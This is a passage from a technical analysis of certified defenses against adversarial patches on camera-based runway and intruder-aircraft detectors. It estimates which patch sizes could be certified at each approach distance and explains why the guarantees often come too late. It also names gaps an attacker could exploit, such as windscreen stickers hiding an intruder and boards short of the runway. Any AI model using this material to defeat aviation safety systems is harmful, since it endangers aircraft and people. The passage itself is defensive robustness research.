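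PBCAT reduced AP for people on clean images only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%, a loss similar to ObjectSeeker's on its own benchmarks. PBCAT changes only the detector's weights, so the detector runs once per image at its normal speed, whereas ObjectSeeker runs its detector 121 times per image by default.

PBCAT's benefit varies between detectors, however. Against the same type of patch, it raised AP from 2.4% to 56.3% for DN-DETR but only from 53.9% to 58.0% for FCOS. Scores were also much lower in a test that used a different attack on COCO, a harder dataset. When every object carried a patch covering 1% to 5% of its box, AP was 37.8% averaged over all classes and 34.5% for people.

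A better attack could reduce any of these figures further. The figures also don't show whether PBCAT would outperform a certified defense against the same attack. Li and colleagues describe certified methods as slow and limited to tiny changes, but they cite only noise-based smoothing methods, not patch certificates. PBCAT could also be combined with a certified defense. ObjectSeeker's proof doesn't depend on how its base detector was trained, so it would still hold with a PBCAT-trained one.

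Patch removal may be harder to adapt to aviation. The white stripes at a runway threshold and a small aircraft against the sky both produce the sharp changes in pixel values that LGS smooths away. A system that mistakes either for a patch would hide the stripes or the aircraft even without an attack. Viewing angle could also be a problem. In the tests with printed patches, defenses did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera directly, and an upright board under the approach path would face an arriving aircraft at such an angle.

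## What could be certified on an approach or an encounter

Nobody appears to have published a patch certificate measured on runway images or on images of one aircraft taken from another. The closest work proves other kinds of robustness. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates guaranteed bounds on the overlap between a runway detector's box and the true box when the image is perturbed. Its runway test used 40 synthetic LARD images showing Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 600 m to 2,000 m from the runway.

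*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies formal verification to an Airbus prototype. It covers three common types of image perturbation and identifies the limited scalability of verification as a significant challenge. Larger networks and higher-resolution images remain future work. Bougacha and colleagues also mention a study by Kouvaros and colleagues that verifies networks that find key points for estimating an aircraft's pose.

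The patch sizes below are therefore calculations, not measurements. They apply ObjectSeeker's half-image masks to the pixel sizes of runways and intruders.

### A patch on the runway

ObjectSeeker draws k lines along each axis, at a spacing of

s = ⌈W / (k + 1)⌉

pixels, where W is the width or height of the image. On a 1,024-pixel LARD 2.0 image, the default of 30 lines gives a spacing of 34 pixels.

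Suppose an object d pixels wide carries a patch p pixels wide. Wherever the patch is, at least (d − p)/2 pixels of the object lie on one side of it. The nearest usable line on that side may be up to s pixels from the patch, and the mask hides everything from that line onwards. This leaves at least (d − p)/2 − s pixels of the object visible. Let v be the width of the narrowest visible strip from which the base detector still draws a good enough box. The object then has a certificate if

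d ≥ p + 2(s + v)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a line may happen to fall closer to the patch. It can be met along either axis, with the object's width and vertical lines or with its height and horizontal lines. Only the patch's size along the chosen axis matters.

At 280 m from the threshold, the runway's box is 142 pixels wide. If the detector needs a strip 20 pixels wide, the largest patch that can be certified is 142 − 2 × (34 + 20) = 34 pixels wide. A square of that width covers 0.11% of the image and corresponds to an upright board almost 11 m wide. The patch's height doesn't matter here, so the certificate would also cover a 10 m strip painted along the whole centreline.

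The table gives the largest square patch for other distances and settings. The finer setting uses 102 lines per axis, which reduces the spacing to 10 pixels but requires 408 masked images instead of 120.

| Distance to threshold | Runway's box (pixels) | 30 lines, v = 20 | 102 lines, v = 20 | 102 lines, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 m | 142 × 89 | 34 pixels (0.11%) | 82 pixels (0.64%) | 102 pixels (1.0%) |
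| 500 m | 80 × 64 | none | 20 pixels (0.04%) | 40 pixels (0.15%) |
| 1,000 m | 40 × 45 | none | none | 5 pixels (0.002%) |
| 2,000 m | 20 × 32 | none | none | none |
| 6,000 m | 7 × 16 | none | none | none |

With the default lines and v = 20, even a one-pixel patch rules out the guarantee until the aircraft is about 370 m from the threshold. The aircraft reaches the end of the LARD 2.0 approach segment just over a second later.

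On VOC, Xiang and colleagues found almost no benefit from using more than 30 lines, but objects in those photographs are usually much wider than the spacing between lines. A runway is narrower than the spacing for most of the approach, so additional lines should help more, but they also take more computing time. The YOLO-RWY detector needed 21.8 milliseconds per image on an onboard computer, so 409 detector passes would take about nine seconds.

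A certificate against a 5-pixel patch at 1,000 m can cover a large marking on the runway. The certificate at that distance uses horizontal lines, so only the patch's height matters, and the shallow viewing angle makes anything painted on the ground look shorter. A marking that covers the full width of the runway and extends 90 m from the threshold is five pixels high in the image.

At 6,000 m, no number of lines is enough to certify the runway if v = 10. Even with a line at every pixel, which would take more than 4,000 passes, the runway would have to be at least 23 pixels wide or high to be certified against a one-pixel patch, and it measures 7 by 16.

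### Why the visible strip has to be measured

The values of 20 and 10 pixels for v are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how narrow a strip of runway a detector can recognize, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower values.

At 280 m, 20 pixels may be too few. The runway tapers from 142 pixels wide at the near end to about 12 at the far end, so the outer parts of its bounding box are mostly grass. In the outermost 20 columns, the only visible runway is a triangle 27 pixels high at one corner of the threshold. It includes some of the threshold markings, but a detector might well need to see more of the runway.

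At 6,000 m, a detector may need fewer than 10 pixels, because detectors can sometimes find an entire runway only 7 pixels wide. If five rows were enough, a line at every pixel would allow a patch four pixels high. The required strip therefore has to be measured separately for each distance and each part of the runway.

It would be simple to measure how much of the runway must stay visible for the detector to find it. A researcher could take clean LARD 2.0 images, hide the runway from each side in small steps, and record when the detector stops producing a usable box. The box must also pass ObjectSeeker's confidence cutoff for masked images, which was never below 0.8 for the YOLOR detector on VOC.

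Even a valid certificate may guarantee little. At 280 m, a full-height box around a 20-pixel strip covers 14% of the runway's box. With ObjectSeeker's default filtering, the certificate guarantees 60% of that coverage, or about 8% of the runway's box. The next stage would need a crop more than 20 times as wide as the box it receives to be sure of including the whole runway.

### A patch beside or short of the runway

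Certifying runway detection against a patch away from the runway requires a line that separates the patch from the runway and a base detector that still finds the runway when much of the scene is hidden.

A gap of 34 pixels always contains one of the default lines. For a tarpaulin beside the runway, that gap is 38 m on the ground when the aircraft is 1,000 m away and 115 m when it is 3,000 m away. The version of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU also requires the runway's box to be more than 51 pixels from the mask, which increases the gaps to about 96 m and 290 m.

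Patches short of the runway are harder to separate from it, because distant ground is compressed into a few rows of the image. If a 10 m board stands 500 m before the threshold, the gap between the board and the runway is about 7 pixels when the aircraft is 3,000 m from the threshold, and reaches 34 pixels at about 1,100 m. With 102 lines, at least one is certain to separate the board from the runway once the aircraft is within about 2,200 m.

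The mask that removes this board hides all the ground in front of the runway, including any approach lights, and leaves the runway, the horizon and the sky. ObjectSeeker's results against far-patches on KITTI suggest that a detector may still detect the runway well, although detecting road vehicles may depend less on their surroundings than detecting a runway does. This could also be tested on clean images, by counting how many runways the detector finds with each half of the image hidden in turn.

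### An intruder a few pixels wide

On the 2,448 by 2,048 pixel images used for AirTrack, 30 lines are 79 pixels apart horizontally and 67 vertically. A Cessna Skyhawk seen head-on from 1,000 m measures 25 by 6 pixels, so it fits between two lines. With v = 20, the condition for a one-pixel patch on the aircraft is not met until the aircraft is about 125 m away, one second before a head-on collision.

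In theory, placing a line at every pixel and setting v = 10 would allow a 3-pixel patch at 1,000 m. In practice, three pixels correspond to 1.3 m, enough to hide the fuselage, and the visible strip would contain only a piece of wing less than half a pixel thick.

Patches elsewhere in the view are easier to handle. A detector doesn't need much context to find an aircraft against the sky, so hiding half of the image may do little harm. This only works if the patch doesn't line up with the intruder, and a sticker on the windscreen might do so for a long time. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed towards a collision, the intruder stays at the same point in the image, so a sticker covering that point hides the intruder until it appears larger than the sticker.

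### Cropping, resolution and smaller masks

A landing system usually knows roughly where the runway should appear, so the defense could process only that part of the image. With 30 lines on a 256-pixel crop, the spacing falls from 34 to 9 pixels without additional passes.

The crop also acts as a mask, since patches outside it have no effect on the detector. This holds only if the patch cannot influence where the crop is placed. If an ordinary detector chooses the crop, as in AirTrack, an attacker may be able to move the crop away from the object.

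The runway's expected position has to be fairly precise, because a 256-pixel crop covers about 16° of the LARD 2.0 camera's view. For most of the approach, the dataset's limits on yaw and sideways offset allow the runway to be anywhere in the middle 88% of the image's width. Inertial sensors and satellite navigation could narrow this range, but the camera would then be less useful as an independent check on satellite navigation.

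Cropping makes finer lines affordable, but it doesn't change the size of the patch relative to the runway.

Higher resolution also helps. Four times as many pixels along each axis would make both the runway and the patch four times as large in pixels, while v may stay about the same. At 6,000 m, the runway would be about 65 pixels high. With lines 10 pixels apart and v = 10, the defense could certify against a patch 25 pixels high, equivalent to an upright board 42 m high. This would take more than 1,600 passes on the full image, but only 204 on a 512-pixel crop. The benefit depends on the extra pixels containing real detail, which haze or an imperfect lens could prevent.

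Masks designed for a particular patch size, like PatchCleanser's, may help even more. ObjectSeeker's proof also works with these masks if at least one removes the whole patch.

For a runway, full-width horizontal strips would be a simple choice of masks. PatchCleanser's rule for mask widths gives their height. The table compares the options at 1,000 m for a patch 9 pixels high, the apparent size of a 10 m board at that distance.

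| Setup | Masked images | Rows of runway visible in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Half-image masks, full image | 120 | 0 of 45 |
| Half-image masks, 256-pixel crop | 120 | 9 of 45 |
| Half-image masks, same crop at four times the resolution | 120 | 38 of 180 |
| Horizontal strips, 256-pixel crop | 28 | 28 of 45 |
| Horizontal strips, same crop at four times the resolution | 30 | 111 of 180 |

The strips leave runway visible on both sides of the patch, so the detector may draw a box around the whole runway. The guaranteed coverage would then be 60%, the most the default filtering allows. A certificate might be possible even at 6,000 m, where a 10 m board touches at most three rows and strips four rows high would leave 12 of the runway's 16 rows visible. This depends on whether a detector can find a runway 7 pixels wide with a gap in it, which would also have to be measured.

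The drawback is that the defender must choose a maximum patch size. The same 10 m board spans 9 pixels at 1,000 m and 32 at 280 m, so the strips would have to grow during the approach. A windscreen sticker 32 pixels high would exceed the limit at 1,000 m, and the certificate would not hold.

Band voting on the crop offers no clear advantage over half-image masks. Suppose a band votes for "runway" only if it contains at least v columns of the runway, and otherwise abstains. With bands b pixels wide, a runway d pixels wide receives d + b + 1 − 2v votes, and a patch p pixels wide can change p + b − 1 of them. At 280 m, with 37-pixel bands and v = 20, the runway receives 140 votes, which gives a certificate against patches up to 33 pixels wide, almost the same as with 30 lines on the full image. Cropping removes empty bands but doesn't change these numbers. The vote also establishes only that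 the crop contains a runway, without giving its bounding box.

The effect of these changes on clean accuracy has not been measured. More masks give the detector more chances to mistake a mask edge for a runway, but on VOC, increasing the number of lines lowered ObjectSeeker's AP by less than half a point.

### From single frames to a track

A system that combines frames doesn't need a certificate for every frame. If three frames have certificates, the detector is guaranteed to find the object in all three, even if the same patch appears throughout the flight.

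Suppose a tracker reports an aircraft after three detections in five frames. If frames were independent, a certified recall of 60% would guarantee a report in 68% of five-frame windows. A certified recall of 18%, ObjectSeeker's result against over-patches on VOC, would guarantee one in only 4%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real figures could be quite different, and finding them would require researchers to report how certified frames are distributed over time.

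Continuing a track is harder to certify. Ghosh and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position from earlier frames and corrects the prediction with each new detection. In frames without a certificate, an attacker may be able to add false boxes that gradually pull the prediction away from the real aircraft. When a certified frame follows, the detector's list includes the correct box, but the tracker might reject it as too far from the predicted position. A guarantee for the track would need a proof that also covers the filter.

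The standard that Ghosh and colleagues follow also requires the estimated range to be within 15% of the true value. If a tracker estimates range from apparent size, a certificate that accepts any overlap between the predicted and true boxes cannot show that this requirement is met. Even a box with the correct shape and centre would need an IoU of about 0.76 to stay within the limit.

AirTrack aligns successive frames before detecting aircraft. A defense for such a detector would have to remove the patch from every frame the network receives, and the patch may be in a different place in each.

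### A certificate for a whole episode

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines certificates over time for robots. It protects vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each query, the model receives new images and returns a short series of movements. These movements affect what the robot's cameras see next, so a certificate for one query doesn't cover the rest of the task.

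The method uses a covering set of square masks, as PatchCleanser does. At each query, it works as follows:

1. Apply one mask and record the model's action.
2. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in turn, and compare each new action with the first one.
3. If all the differences are within tolerance, carry out the first action and mark the query as certified.
4. Otherwise, try the next mask. If every mask fails, carry out the action with the smallest recorded difference, without a certificate.

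One of the second masks must hide the patch, so one of the actions in step 2 is the same as it would be without an attack. The action the robot takes is within tolerance of that one. If every query passes, the whole episode is certified, even if the patch moves between queries.

The tolerance is necessary because movements are continuous and never match exactly. Lu and colleagues measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the action. They then use separate clean episodes, meaning episodes without an attack, to choose a common multiplier that lets a new clean episode pass with at least a chosen probability. This probability was 50% in the main experiments, so up to half of clean episodes could fail to get a certificate. A higher pass rate requires a looser tolerance.

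The episode certificate guarantees consistent actions but not success. To prove success, Lu and colleagues also assume that the robot completes the task whenever all its actions stay within tolerance of the attack-free ones. Someone would have to establish this separately for each task.

In simulated tests with patches, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks with a certificate for the whole episode. π0 completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with such a certificate. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with a patch and the defense. Three of those six had a certificate for every query. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate.

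This method could suit the later stages of a landing system, which box certificates don't protect. Pose is continuous too, and its tolerance could be set in metres and degrees. But requiring every frame to pass would be very strict. If each of the roughly 800 frames in an approach passed independently with a probability of 99%, only about 0.03% of approaches would get a certificate. Requiring one certified position every few seconds would be more realistic, with inertial sensors covering the gaps.

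The rule could fail dangerously in avoiding intruders if the intruder fits behind one of the masks. When the first mask leaves the intruder visible, the model may advise a climb, but one of the second masks then hides the intruder and the advice changes to "clear of conflict", so that first mask fails. If the first mask hides the intruder, the model advises "clear of conflict" under every second mask, so the mask passes and the method would certify the decision to do nothing. The proof remains correct because the action matches an attack-free prediction, but the intruder is hidden in that prediction too.

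### From missed frames to collision risk

A simulator can estimate how much uncertified frames matter. Smyers and colleagues ran their baseline detector through 8,640 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoidance. With the detector and controller running, 14.3% of the encounters still ended in one.

Detection scores predicted this outcome only roughly. A second detector, trained on a narrower range of conditions, had higher recall on test images (92.8% against 90.7%) but also a higher collision rate (16.5%). The baseline found 98.8% of Boeing 737s and 89.7% of King Airs, yet near-collisions were slightly more common with the 737 (14.1% against 13.2%). Missed detections probably don't explain all the remaining near-collisions, so a study of patches should include a run with a perfect detector for comparison.

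Researchers could study certificates by giving the controller only the detections from frames where a certificate holds. This represents an attacker who hides the intruder in every other frame. In the AVOIDDS simulator, a detection triggers a separate request for the intruder's position, so it would be enough to certify that the predicted box overlaps the intruder at all. A system that relies on the camera for position would need a tighter guarantee.

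Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) show in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* that missing an intruder raises collision risk more in some frames than in others. For each situation, they calculate the future collision risk when the detector finds the intruder and when it doesn't. The difference is greatest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision, and small when a collision is already inevitable.

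They then trained a detector with more images from the situations where a miss is most dangerous and added the risk to the training objective. Over 1,000 simulated encounters, this reduced near mid-air collisions by 37%, while recall on ordinary test images rose only from 38% to 39%. Certified recall could be weighted in the same way, so that a certificate at a critical moment counts for more than one that comes too late.

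Certificates against patches on the intruder can come too late for an avoidance manoeuvre. The controller used by Corso and colleagues climbs or descends at 8 m/s, so gaining 100 feet of separation takes about four seconds, not counting the time needed to begin the manoeuvre. At a closing speed of 130 m/s, the detector must find the intruder at least 500 m away, where a Skyhawk is 50 pixels wide. The default masks offer no guarantee for a patch on the aircraft until it is about 125 m away.

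The risk calculation could also include an attacker directly. Corso and colleagues use a setting, α, that ranges from the average outcome at 0 to the worst possible sequence of errors at 1. If misses are impossible in certified situations and possible in all others, the result at α = 1 is the worst an attacker could achieve by hiding the intruder. This result would not account for false boxes. The method also assumes that each detection depends only on the current situation, so it doesn't yet apply to systems that filter detections over time, such as AirTrack.
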